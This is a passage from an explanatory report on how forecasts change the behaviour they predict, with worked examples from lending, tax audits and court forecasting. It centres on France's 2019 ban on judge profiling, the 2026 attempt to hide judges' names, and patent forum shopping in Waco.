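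*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes precisely between gaming and improvement. Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome the institution cares about, while improvement changes both. In the paper's example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If engineers contribute because they are already good, an applicant who starts contributing to get the job is gaming. If contributing teaches people to program, the company's rule produces better engineers. Past data may fit both explanations equally well.

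"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that finding rules that reward improvement is unavoidably hard, since any method that could reliably find them would also reveal which features cause which. But a rule doesn't have to use causes directly. A coding test measures skill without creating it, and it still encourages people to learn if learning is the easiest way to pass.

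This definition of improvement gives odd results in court. A litigation forecast predicts the ruling, so anything that changes the ruling counts as improvement, whether a newly discovered document or a more persuasive advocate. Miller, Milli and Hardt acknowledge that people usually judge whether adaptation is good or bad from the point of view of whoever runs the system. In a lawsuit, the two sides would classify the same tactic differently.

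### Do people know the rule and respond well?

Everything so far assumes that people know the rule and choose the best response to it. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) says that assuming full knowledge is useful for studying the worst case but far from realistic. Researchers have proposed several models of partial knowledge but have not agreed on one.

The best field evidence comes from Kenya. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a smartphone app that imitated those of digital lenders. It recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them based on that use. In some weeks, it offered a random payment for a single behaviour. Each cent offered per text message raised the number sent by about 25 a week, but each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number called by only 0.5.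 In other weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if its model predicted, for example, that the user had a high income.

People did respond, and those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than those at the 10th. When participants learned how the rule worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average. Models that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to change lost only about 8 per cent. But even before anyone tried to game the models, phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income and in intelligence. The experiment also ran for only about 16 weeks, so it may understate what people could learn to do over several years.

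Manipulation can be expensive when the stakes are larger. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility formula for social programmes. The manipulation that followed cost the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

People who know the rule may still respond to it poorly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 Americans the true weights of a model that predicted college admission. They asked each person how a relative should divide ten hours among parts of an application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. The first hours spent on any part raised its score the most.

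| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 21 of 27 |
| 4 | Equal | 14 of 25 |
| 2 | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| 4 | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, participants typically spent too little time on the most important part and too much on the least important one. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such clumsy gaming can harm the institution. This happens when many qualified people misjudge and fall just short of the cut-off while unqualified people overshoot it. The study was a five-minute exercise about an imaginary application, so it is better evidence about ordinary applicants than about tax advisers or law firms, which deal with the same rules repeatedly.

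Hiding the rule can also cause problems. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies an institution that keeps its rule secret but chooses it as if people knew it. Small errors in people's guesses can then make the approach fail. Suppose the lender hides its cut-off of 650 and applicants think it is 640. People with true scores between 590 and 640 pay to raise them to 640, and the lender rejects them all. Those between 640 and 650 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and are rejected too. The lender loses all 50 of the good risks between 600 and 650 because the applicants' guess was ten points too low.

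Secrets also tend to leak. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who shared ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups. They suggest that, because such knowledge spreads gradually, an institution could raise its cut-off gradually too, instead of burdening everyone from the first day.

### Defiance

Loan applicants want a favourable prediction, whether or not it is accurate, but some people want the prediction to be wrong. A tax evader wants the tax authority to expect honesty, and a judge who dislikes being treated as predictable might deliberately rule differently from a confident forecast.

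If an opponent always does the opposite of the forecast, the forecasts swing back and forth for ever as the model is retrained, but much milder defiance is enough to make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose a judge normally grants 90 per cent of a type of application, but only 30 per cent when a published forecast puts the chance above 80 per cent. A forecast of 80 per cent or less is too low, because the judge then grants 90 per cent, and any higher forecast is too high, because the judge then grants only 30 per cent. There is no fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct once published, because the grant rate drops abruptly when the forecast passes 80 per cent.

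The forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. If it announces 80 per cent in five cases out of six and 81 per cent in the sixth, the judge grants 80 per cent of the applications overall. No single forecast would have done noticeably better on those same cases, so this is close to the kind of stable mixture that Farina and Perdomo prove always exists under their assumptions. They point out that people respond to the forecast they receive, not to the mixture. Here the forecasts are accurate only across all the cases together, because the judge grants 90 per cent of the applications with a forecast of 80 and 30 per cent of those with a forecast of 81.

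### An inspection game

Self-interest can produce such randomness, as in tax enforcement. Suppose a taxpayer owes $100. An audit costs the authority $40 and always uncovers evasion, and a caught evader pays the tax plus a $300 fine.

| | Taxpayer is honest | Taxpayer evades |
|---|---|---|
| Authority audits | Taxpayer pays $100, authority keeps $60 | Taxpayer pays $400, authority keeps $360 |
| Authority does not audit | Taxpayer pays $100, authority keeps $100 | Taxpayer pays nothing, authority gets nothing |

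No pair of fixed choices can last. If the authority audits everyone, nobody evades, so it could save $40 a return by stopping. If it audits nobody, everyone evades, so audits become very profitable. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with set probabilities.

- **Audits.** Honesty costs the taxpayer $100, and evasion costs $400 multiplied by the chance of an audit. The two are equal when the authority audits 25 per cent of returns.
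- **Evasion.** An audit costs $40 and brings in an extra $400 if the taxpayer has evaded. It breaks even when 10 per cent of taxpayers evade.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the cost of an audit halved, the authority would still audit 25 per cent of returns, but evasion would fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

If the tax authority uses a forecasting model trained on old data, it might find that 60 per cent of one type of return hides income and start auditing every return of that type. Once taxpayers find out, evasion costs them $400 instead of $100, so they stop, and the forecast of 60 per cent becomes far too high. Retraining the model on the new data gives a forecast of zero. The auditors then move elsewhere, and evasion comes back.

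Any forecast of tax evasion above 10 per cent makes audits worthwhile, which drives evasion to zero, while any forecast below 10 per cent makes audits a waste of money and drives evasion to 100 per cent. Only a forecast of exactly 10 per cent can come true, and only if the authority then audits a quarter of the returns. But at 10 per cent, auditing and not auditing are equally good, so the forecast doesn't help the authority choose between them.

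The model can still be useful despite this loss of accuracy. If 60 per cent of these taxpayers had evaded and the authority had audited none of them, it would have collected an average of $40 a return. In equilibrium it keeps $90, although only one audit in ten finds anything. An authority that judged its model by the share of audits that uncovered evasion would conclude that its results had got worse.

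The authority can do slightly better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it publicly promises to audit just over 25 per cent of returns, everyone pays and it keeps almost $90 a return. But the promise is hard to keep, because every audit then costs $40 and finds nothing. Anagnostides and colleagues draw the same distinction for predictive models. A performatively optimal model corresponds to the equilibrium of a game in which the institution commits first, and a performatively stable one to a Nash equilibrium.

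Real taxpayers are less responsive than this. Some would never cheat, many have little idea of the audit rate, and others make honest mistakes that no audit policy would deter. Auditors can use forecasts about these people without making the forecasts less accurate. Forecasts are most likely to fail for well-advised people who are evading on purpose.

### Several forecasters at once

The inspection game has one forecaster, but both sides in a lawsuit can have a model, and so can every bank in a lending market. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to cases where each forecaster's data depend on everyone's models. Its examples include universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admissions rules at once, and mapping apps whose combined recommendations determine how long each road takes to drive.

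Forecasters whose models change the data can reach two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, retraining would leave every forecaster's model unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no forecaster can lower its error by changing its model, even after accounting for how that change would affect the data.

For the coin that responds to its forecast, a single forecaster who retrained settled on a 75 per cent chance of heads, while the optimal forecast was an exaggerated 83.3 per cent. If two forecasters share the same total influence equally, retraining still leads both to 75 per cent, but in the Nash equilibrium each forecasts 78.6 per cent and the true chance is 75.7 per cent. They exaggerate less than a single forecaster would because each controls only half of the feedback. With more forecasters, the Nash forecast moves even closer to 75 per cent.

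Narang and colleagues prove that if the forecasters' combined influence is small enough, there is exactly one stable equilibrium and joint retraining converges to it. Suppose each extra minute in one app's forecast sends enough drivers elsewhere to shorten the actual journey by 0.3 minutes. An app on its own settles quickly, because each round of retraining cuts its error to 30% of its previous size. If four such apps retrain together, their combined influence is 1.2, so an initial forecast one minute too high in all four leads to errors of 1.2 minutes, then 1.44, then 1.73, alternating between too low and too high. Convergence depends on total influence rather than the number of apps, so four apps that divided one app's users between them would still settle.

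Nash equilibria are harder to find than stable equilibria. The methods that Narang and colleagues propose for finding them require stronger conditions, and the faster ones require each forecaster to know or estimate how its own model affects the data. Which kind of equilibrium is better for society as a whole was an open question when Narang and colleagues wrote.

A later paper, *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025), tries to remove the limit on influence by looking for stable equilibria no matter how the data respond. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret result has no such limit either, and each forecaster needs to see only its own losses. Narang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that all forecasters can see each other's models, which is more plausible for universities with published admissions rules than for opposing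 law firms.

Farina and Perdomo obtain a weaker equilibrium, however. It is a mixture of past rounds, each containing the models that all the forecasters used at the same time. To reproduce it later, the forecasters would all have to draw their models from the same round. The guarantee would not apply if each drew independently, and opponents in a lawsuit have little reason to coordinate.

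## What did France ban, and why?

A lender or tax authority that faces strategic responses can change its own rule, but French courts faced forecasts that other people were making about them. Parliament responded in March 2019 by making judge profiling a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Judge profiling means using a named judge's past decisions to evaluate, compare or predict that judge's conduct.

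The ban is one paragraph in article 33 of Law 2019-222 of 23 March 2019, a broad reform of the justice system. Article 33 added the paragraph to two codes because France has two sets of courts. Article L. 111-13 of the judicial organisation code applies to the civil and criminal courts. Article L. 10 of the administrative justice code applies to the courts that hear disputes with the state, such as appeals against deportation. The Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2020), an examination dossier from the country's highest administrative court, reproduces the administrative version and much of the official record behind it.

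### What the text covers

The ban protects *magistrats*, a French term that covers both judges and prosecutors, and members of the registry, who manage a court's files and procedure. Parliament's first draft mentioned only registry civil servants. The government widened this in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 800* to give the same protection to the clerks of the commercial courts, who are not civil servants. The ban does not protect lawyers.

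Nobody may reuse these people's identity data to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" their professional practices. The ban covers reuse that has the effect of profiling them, even if that wasn't its purpose. A study of sentencing that happened to reveal which judges were strictest could therefore break the law. The ban also covers "actual or supposed" practices, so a profile is illegal whether or not it is accurate.

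The paragraph contains no prison term of its own but refers to three articles of the penal code, as Terlier, Forteza and colleagues explained in *Amendement n° 1425* (2018), the parliamentary amendment that created the ban. Article 226-18 punishes the unfair collection of personal data with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. Articles 226-24 and 226-31 add other penalties, and the sanctions in France's 1978 data protection act can also apply. So Parliament used the penalty for an existing data offence instead of devising one for profiling.

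France's ban applies only to analysis that uses judges' identity data. A company can still train a model on every published judgment if it leaves out who the judges were. *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) describes the ban's target as profiles meant to identify judges' personal preferences and perhaps their biases. English-language reports often gave the impression that France had banned all statistics about court decisions. A typical title is *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

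| Activity | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Reporting that a named judge gave a particular ruling | No |
| Counting how often a named judge rejects deportation appeals | Yes |
| Ranking a court's judges by severity | Yes |
| Forecasting how a named judge will rule | Yes |
| Forecasting a claim's chances from all similar judgments | No |
| Comparing the average damages that two courts award | No |
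| Comparing lawyers' success rates | No |

Small courts are a harder case because an average can describe one judge's practice even when the analyst has not used identity data. If one judge hears all of a court's family cases, the court's average for those cases is also that judge's, and anyone who knows the judge's name can attribute it to them.

It is also unclear how far the ban reaches beyond published judgments. In its review, the Constitutional Council described the rule as covering identity data in decisions that courts make available electronically. On that reading, a lawyer who keeps private notes on the judges she appears before is not breaking the law.

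### From open data to a ban

Until 2016, the public could read only some French court decisions. The official website Légifrance published decisions of the two highest courts and a selection from the lower ones. The Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 required all judgments to be available to the public for free, after an analysis of the risk that readers could identify the people in them. The government announced an implementing decree for January 2017 but never issued it.

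By then, Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and programmer, had already used machine learning to extract the results of large numbers of administrative cases. His website, SupraLegem, compared presiding judges by how often they rejected asylum and deportation appeals, and reported wide differences between them.

The judges' unions were divided over whether published judgments should include judges' names. Benesty, writing as pommedeterresautee, later described the dispute in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*. The Justice Ministry had cited SupraLegem and his testimony to argue that names added nothing to the kind of analysis he did but increased the risk of misuse. It feared personalised campaigns, and that people would lose confidence in the courts if they came to believe that results depended on the judge rather than the law. The ministry's argument about names is more convincing for forecasting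 than for scrutiny. A model may predict deportation appeals well enough without the judge's name, but nobody can check whether judges treat similar appeals differently without knowing which judge decided which case.

The ministry made these points to an official study group on open court data led by Loïc Cadiet, a law professor. The group delivered its report, dated 2017, to the justice minister in January 2018. It expected open data to document practices previously known only to people who worked in a particular court, but it doubted that software would always describe them correctly. There might be too few judgments on a question, past judgments might contain repeated errors or biases that a model would copy, and a change in the law could make old judgments irrelevant. The group also disliked the word "predictive" because the tools estimated probabilities and did not foretell results.

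Cadiet's group also warned that "performative effects" could develop if lawyers and judges themselves used such tools more and more. But the remedies it proposed then were much milder than a criminal ban: making companies disclose how their algorithms worked, giving public authorities a flexible power of oversight, or having an independent body certify quality, as with ISO standards.

Parliament then had to decide how much of each judgment to publish. The government's bill would have removed names, including judges' names, when publication threatened someone's safety or privacy. The Senate went much further and wanted to prevent "any risk" that readers could identify judges, court staff or parties, and any risk to judges' freedom of judgement. The National Assembly's law committee objected that this would end open data in practice, because courts would have to delete whole passages before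 publishing anything.

The Assembly treated parties and judges differently. According to a government written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, courts must always remove the names of parties and third parties, but they remove identifying details of judges and registry staff only when disclosure would endanger safety or privacy. In *Amendement n° CL721*, Forteza and Belhamiti had proposed to rule out any reuse of judges' names, while noting that no country in Europe hid them. Their amendment lapsed, but a narrower version of the idea succeeded.

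On 15 November 2018, Jean Terlier, Paula Forteza and the rest of the governing party's deputies proposed the profiling ban, and the Assembly adopted it. They wanted to stop anyone from using judges' published names to show, for example, that one judge was harsher than another, or that a judge sided with female claimants more often than with male ones. Their companion amendment, *Amendement n° 1448* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), named rankings of judges as a particular concern. The ban was part of a compromise in which the names would stay in the judgments, which kept justice public, but nobody could use them to build a record of an individual judge.

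### The Constitutional Council's argument

Opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, to strike down parts of the reform. The Council's *Décision n° 2019-778 DC* (2019) lists conservatives among them, and left-wing deputies filed their own challenge, the *Recours devant le Conseil constitutionnel* (2019). On 21 March 2019, the Council upheld the ban. The Conseil d'Etat dossier reproduces the Council's three-step account of what Parliament was trying to prevent.

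1. People reuse the identity data in published judgments to profile judges.
2. The profiles lead to pressure on judges, or to strategies for choosing the court.
3. The pressure or the choice of court alters the way justice works.

The Council then rejected the constitutional objections in one short paragraph, finding that the ban did not create an unjustified distinction between litigants or upset the balance between the parties' rights. It upheld only the sentence that contains the prohibition and did not rule on the next one, which sets the penalties. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a maximum of five years in prison is proportionate to the offence.

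Choosing a court or judge for a likely favourable verdict is called forum shopping. Performativity is part of the Council's concern about it. Suppose that judges A and B each hear 50 strong cases and 50 weak ones, and that judge A is more generous with both kinds. Someone then publishes the claimants' success rates, which are 60 per cent before judge A and 40 per cent before judge B. All 50 claimants with weak cases before judge B find a way to bring them before judge A, while those with strong cases stay because they expect to win anyway.

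| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before publication** | | |
| Strong cases won | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Weak cases won | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Overall success rate | 60% | 40% |
| **After publication** | | |
| Strong cases won | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Weak cases won | 40 of 100 | None brought |
| Overall success rate | 53% | 60% |

Neither judge has changed, but 110 claimants now win instead of 100, and the ranking has reversed. The published profile was correct until people acted on it. Refitting it to the new cases would make things worse, because it would rank judge B higher even though every claimant is less likely to win before B. The example assumes that claimants can choose their judge, whereas French litigants can sometimes choose a court but not normally the judge.

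A profile can also change a judge's rulings by exposing the judge to pressure. If a profile gives a judge a reputation for leniency, and the resulting threats lead the judge to rule more harshly, the profile becomes inaccurate. But the case for protecting judges does not depend on this effect, because threats harm a judge even when the rulings don't change and the profile stays accurate.

Judges might also move their rulings towards a forecast they have seen, an effect the Council did not mention. Cadiet's group had this in mind when it wrote about judges using the tools themselves. The ban does little to prevent it. Judges may still consult software that reports the average award for a type of injury, as long as it does not identify individual judges, and their own awards could then move towards that average.

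In other respects, the ban is broader than performativity would justify. It covers a historian who compares judges long after they have retired, when the comparison can no longer affect where anyone files a case or how those judges rule. The ban is better understood as a rule about personal data, adopted partly because of performativity.

### Can a profile be accurate?

One argument for the ban is that profiles of French judges would be misleading. Jacques-Henri Stahl made this argument in a 2019 essay that also appears in the Conseil d'Etat dossier. In common-law countries, he wrote, a judge often sits alone and explains at length the personal reasoning behind a ruling. French judges often decide in panels and must keep their deliberations secret, so a judgment does not reveal how each judge voted. He compared sellers of software that predicts rulings to fortune tellers, and was just as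 dismissive of people who claimed to uncover individual judges' views.

Stahl's best example is the president of a chamber, a group of judges within a court, who signs the orders dismissing inadmissible claims for the whole chamber. Suppose a president sits on a panel that rejects 70 of 100 appeals, and also signs 100 orders dismissing inadmissible ones. A simple count gives a rejection rate of 85 per cent. A colleague with the same views who signs no such orders would have a rate of 70 per cent. A comparison of presiding judges, such as SupraLegem's, has to separate these orders from the panel's judgments.

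Panels also make differences between judges less visible, but don't remove them. Suppose three judges decide by majority and vote independently, and two of them each vote to reject half of all appeals. The panel rejects 65 per cent of appeals if the third judge votes to reject 80 per cent, and 35 per cent if the third votes to reject 20 per cent. A 60-point difference between two possible third judges thus becomes a 30-point difference in the published results, which is still easy to detect with enough cases. To attribute it to an individual, an analyst would need panels whose members change and cases that the court assigns more or less at random. Stahl's objections justify distrusting a crude ranking, but they don't show that a careful comparison is impossible.

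An inaccurate profile can also cause trouble. Merton's bank failed because of a false rumour, and claimants could crowd into a court because a bad statistic made it look generous. This supports Parliament's decision to ban profiles of "supposed" practices as well as actual ones. But it is also a reason to let independent researchers check any profile that litigants are already using, which the ban prevents.

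### What the ban costs

The ban's most serious drawback is that it reduces scrutiny of judges. If similar asylum seekers have very different chances depending on the judge, they and the public have a strong interest in knowing. Appeals and comparisons between courts, which a defender of the ban can cite as safeguards, don't reliably reveal such differences. An appeal can correct an individual error, but it deals with one judgment at a time, and a pattern appears only across hundreds. Anyone may still compare courts, but a court's average can hide differences between its judges. A court where one judge rejects 90 per cent of appeals and another rejects 50 per cent can have the same average as a court where both reject 70 per cent.

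Researchers face the same restriction, since the wording the Assembly adopted contains no exception for research or journalism. They can study how rulings vary by court, year or type of case, but a study of differences between judges has to link each ruling to whoever made it. Researchers could replace names with code numbers, but a court might still treat the codes as identity data. Because the ban covers effects as well as purposes, a cautious university may decide not to take the risk.

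Critics also doubted that the ban would stop the people with most to gain from profiling judges. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* reported suspicions that law firms would go on telling clients about judges' biases in confidence, as they always had. A large firm can pool what its lawyers remember from thousands of hearings, which someone who goes to court once in a lifetime cannot do. A published profile would at least be available to both sides, whereas a private one influences where a case goes and the opponent cannot allow for it.

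A firm that secretly compiled profiles from published judgments would be breaking the law just as much as a website that posted them. But prosecutors can find a ranking on a website more easily than a spreadsheet inside a law firm, and notes based on the firm's own hearings may be legal anyway. The ban is therefore better suited to protecting judges from public campaigns, which need a public target, than to preventing forum shopping, for which private knowledge is enough. The argument about forum shopping also needs evidence that judges differ and that litigants exploit the differences.

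According to Legal Futures, a report attached to the 2019 law also included a promise to regulate the algorithms that process court decisions, so that their methods would be transparent. This regulation was closer than the ban to what Cadiet's group had recommended, and it would apply even to forecasts that contain no names.

### The 2026 attempt to hide judges' names

People who wanted more secrecy put pressure on the 2019 compromise. In July 2025, the Ludet report, an official review of open court data, proposed two levels of access. Its fifth proposal, in the copy hosted by the government's information website, Vie publique, would let companies and other professional users obtain judgments with some or all of the usual deletions restored. They would first have to sign an agreement with the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, setting out their duties when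 they reused the judgments or passed them on. The court would then know who held the fuller data, which a simple ban does not allow, but companies would have a better view of the courts than ordinary citizens.

On 18 March 2026, the government introduced a criminal justice bill in the Senate. Article 10 would have hidden the names of judges, registry staff and lawyers in open data and in the copies of judgments that courts give to third parties. Courts would no longer have had to find a threat to someone's safety or privacy before hiding a name. The 2019 ban punishes certain uses of the names but does not remove them. Removing them would have made those uses harder. The Senate adopted the bill on 14 April.

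The National Assembly deleted the article in response to amendments from groups that agree on little else. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that judgments without names would be harder to understand and that lawyers needed full access to defend their clients. He also warned that less analysis of case law would make the law less predictable and that private companies might capture court data. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, developed the last point, arguing that well-funded companies could build their own databases or work out the missing names, while citizens and independent researchers would lose access. The Assembly also adopted amendments to article 10 from the left-wing France Unbowed group (Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° 340*) and the far-right National Rally (Josserand, Allisio and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° 387*).

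Houlié had also signed the 2018 amendment that created the profiling ban. This is not a contradiction, because the amendment assumed that judges' names would normally stay public. But his argument that names help lawyers predict rulings, because judges differ, is in tension with the ban, since the 2019 law forbids using names systematically for that purpose.

A joint committee of the two chambers met on 8 July to settle their differences and kept the deletion of Article 10, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, 2026). Anne Bergantz, who presented the bill in the Assembly, regretted this. She said that she and her Senate counterparts still supported hiding the names, but that the article had found no majority in the Assembly. She thanked the senators for giving it up so that the rest of the bill could pass.

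Article 10 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), is a different article that received that number when Parliament renumbered the law. It concerns pre-trial detention and the appointment of lawyers. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026), from the parliamentary television channel, reports that the Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 23 July. The Justice Ministry's guide to when the law takes effect, the Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces' *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026), gives the law the same date.

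Judges' names therefore remain in published judgments unless there is a specific risk to safety or privacy, and the 2019 profiling ban remains in force. It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used the ban. Neither Houlié nor K/Bidi and colleagues cited a prosecution when they argued for keeping the names public, and nobody mentioned one when the joint committee discussed article 10. An absence of prosecutions would not show whether the ban works, because companies might be obeying it or might be profiling judges privately, where prosecutors are unlikely to look.

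## Do forecasts of judges change which cases are brought?

The French concern about forum shopping makes sense only if the choice of judge affects the result. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. The law lists factors judges may consider but doesn't specify how to weigh them, which leaves a lot to the individual judge.

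The study covers 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. About 67 per cent of the children went to live with their mother and 22 per cent with their father, and the rest divided their time between the two. A language model extracted facts from the judgments, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted and where the parents lived. Zambrano then trained a separate prediction model for each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges.

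France bans judge profiling, so Zambrano separated the part of each judgment that named the judge from the part that gave the result. He replaced the names with seven-letter French words, such as Anatole and Gargote, and used the file name to match each false name to a result. No real name appeared next to an outcome. But the study gives each judge's city, years of rulings and number of cases, which might be enough for a local lawyer to recognise some of the judges.

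Zambrano measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and gave the three outcomes equal weight. The best model of a single judge scored 92.85 on 63 rulings by that judge, and the best general model scored 82.63 on 2,376 rulings by many judges. Comparing these scores directly is misleading because the two sets of rulings are so different. The gap was smaller when Zambrano tested both kinds of model on the same rulings.

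| Method | Average score of the judge's own model | Average score of the general model | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85 | 79 | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 82 | 79 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector | 83 | 77 | 9 of 13 |

Knowing the judge therefore seems to add roughly three to six points, and even this may be too high. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so their models also learned the habits of the local court and its lawyers. Siblings usually get the same ruling, and Zambrano apparently didn't keep them together when he set aside rulings for testing, which would help a judge's own model more than the general one. With the random forest method, seven of the 13 judges' rulings were predicted better by some other judge's model than by their own. Chance explains some of that, since the test sets were small, but the result suggests that the judges'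 patterns are less distinctive than Zambrano concludes.

The parents' requests and the child's wishes were by far the most useful facts. Without them, the general random forest model's score fell from 79 to 61. But parents may decide what to ask for with the judge in mind. If a lawyer expects a judge to refuse shared custody, the client may never request it, and the judge's influence will then look like the parent's choice.

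Something similar may explain why judges' records added little in a much larger American study. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 states. At each filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. They trained it on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest.

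The model was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always predicting a settlement. A simpler version, which used such details as the court, the type of case and the kinds of party, was right 58 per cent of the time. When the full model gave either a win or a loss a chance above 90 per cent, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it gave chances that high for only about one filing in 20. In the hardest cases, the full model's extra information didn't help.

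Lera and colleagues point out that a judge's influence may already be visible in how lawyers plead a case and in how similar cases ended. Their model also had little information about each judge beyond how often plaintiffs had won similar cases before that judge, whereas Zambrano built a separate model for each judge. The two studies are compatible, because a judge's identity probably matters most where the law leaves the judge a wide choice, and a single win rate is a poor summary of a judge.

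### Patent suits in Waco

The best-documented American example of forum shopping is the filing of patent suits in Waco, Texas. Until July 2022, anyone who filed one there could count on getting Judge Alan Albright, because he was the only district judge in that division of the federal court. Albright had been a patent lawyer and made it known that he wanted patent cases. He set early deadlines, simplified the exchange of evidence and brought cases to trial in about two years.

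According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), Albright's predecessor handled 44 patent cases in 16 years, while Albright received 2,522 in less than four. The share of all US patent suits filed in his district, the Western District of Texas, rose from 3 per cent in 2018 to 24 per cent in 2021, and nearly all of those suits went to him. Filings fell over the same period in Delaware, eastern Texas and parts of California, which suggests that many plaintiffs were moving suits they would have brought anyway. Trials came so quickly that defendants adapted too, seldom asking the Waco court to pause a case while the patent office reviewed the patent.

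On 25 July 2022, the chief judge of the Western District of Texas ordered that patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among 12 judges. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* reports that the district averaged 82 patent suits a month in the first half of 2022 and 64 a month from August to December. RPX's *Despite Order Targeting Judge Albright, West Texas Patent Litigation Dipped* attributes a sharp drop in the first three weeks mainly to companies that own patents but don't make products, which had probably paused to rethink their plans. But the district was still the busiest in the country for patent suits that December, according to Bloomberg Tax's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* (2022).

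In practice, the assignments were far from random. With 12 judges, each should have received about 8 per cent of the Waco cases, as Goodwin (2023) calculated. Albright received nearly half of them in the first seven months, according to the copy of the firm's analysis in Mondaq's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments Rules*. One possible reason is that courts often send related lawsuits to the same judge. Because a plaintiff who filed in Waco still had a good chance of getting Albright, the modest fall in filings does not show that plaintiffs had cared little about the judge, and it is weak evidence about what a true lottery would do. By 2026, when Albright was preparing to leave the bench, he was no longer the top patent judge even in his own district, as Law360's *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?* reports.

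In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, called for judges to be assigned at random from across the whole district when a civil suit seeks to block or compel government action throughout a state or the country. It was mainly concerned about plaintiffs filing challenges to government policies in divisions with only one or two judges. District courts can decline to follow the policy, and it doesn't cover ordinary patent suits between companies.

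Random assignment counters forum shopping without restricting what anyone may know or publish about judges. Litigants can study every judge in the district, but they can't use what they learn to choose one. They can still use that knowledge after a judge is assigned, for example when deciding how much to offer in a settlement.

### Commercial judge analytics

The Waco figures show that litigants act on what they expect from a judge, but those expectations may not have come from a predictive model, since any patent lawyer could read Albright's procedures and see how fast his cases moved.

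Companies sell information about judges. Soon after the 2022 order, *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance*, a page from the vendor Lex Machina, listed how many patent cases each judge in the district had received. Albright had 2,524 and the next highest had 331, so a plaintiff could see that the new lottery might send a case to Albright, who was very experienced in patent cases, or to one of many judges with little patent experience.

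It is much less clear whether such products change where people file. Cesta (2024), in *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics*, reviewed work on regulating these tools and found very little empirical research on their effects. The literature lists forum shopping as a risk, but this is a prediction about litigants, not a measurement of their behaviour. A convincing study would need to compare similar law firms that gained access to the software at different times.

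Cesta describes a litigant in Australia who openly used a judge's statistics. After losing a migration case in 2015, the applicant appealed on the ground of bias, with evidence that the judge had rejected 252 of 254 such applications. The appeal failed. The statistic changed the applicant's argument but not the choice of court.

### How a forecast can settle a case

The evidence is better on settlement, where a forecast can matter even if nobody can choose the judge. Suppose a claimant sues for 100 and a trial would cost each side 8. The claimant thinks the chance of winning is 70 per cent, so expects to gain 70 − 8 = 62 from a trial. The defendant thinks the claimant's chance is 50 per cent, so expects to lose 50 + 8 = 58. The claimant won't accept less than 62 and the defendant won't pay more than 58, so they go to trial.

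Suppose both sides see and believe a forecast that the claimant has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The claimant will accept anything above 52 and the defendant will pay anything below 68, so they could settle for any amount in between. If the forecast leads them to settle, there will be no judgment to test it against.

| | Claimant's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Claimant's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Result |
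|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 70% | 50% | 62 | 58 | Trial |
| Both see a forecast of 60% | 60% | 60% | 52 | 68 | Settlement possible |
| No forecast, closer estimates | 60% | 50% | 52 | 58 | Settlement possible |
| Only the claimant sees a forecast of 70% | 70% | 50% | 62 | 58 | Trial |

In this example, the two sides can settle if the claimant's estimate is no more than 16 points above the defendant's, because settling saves them 16 in costs. A shared forecast closes the gap between their estimates, but a private one can widen it and cause a trial.

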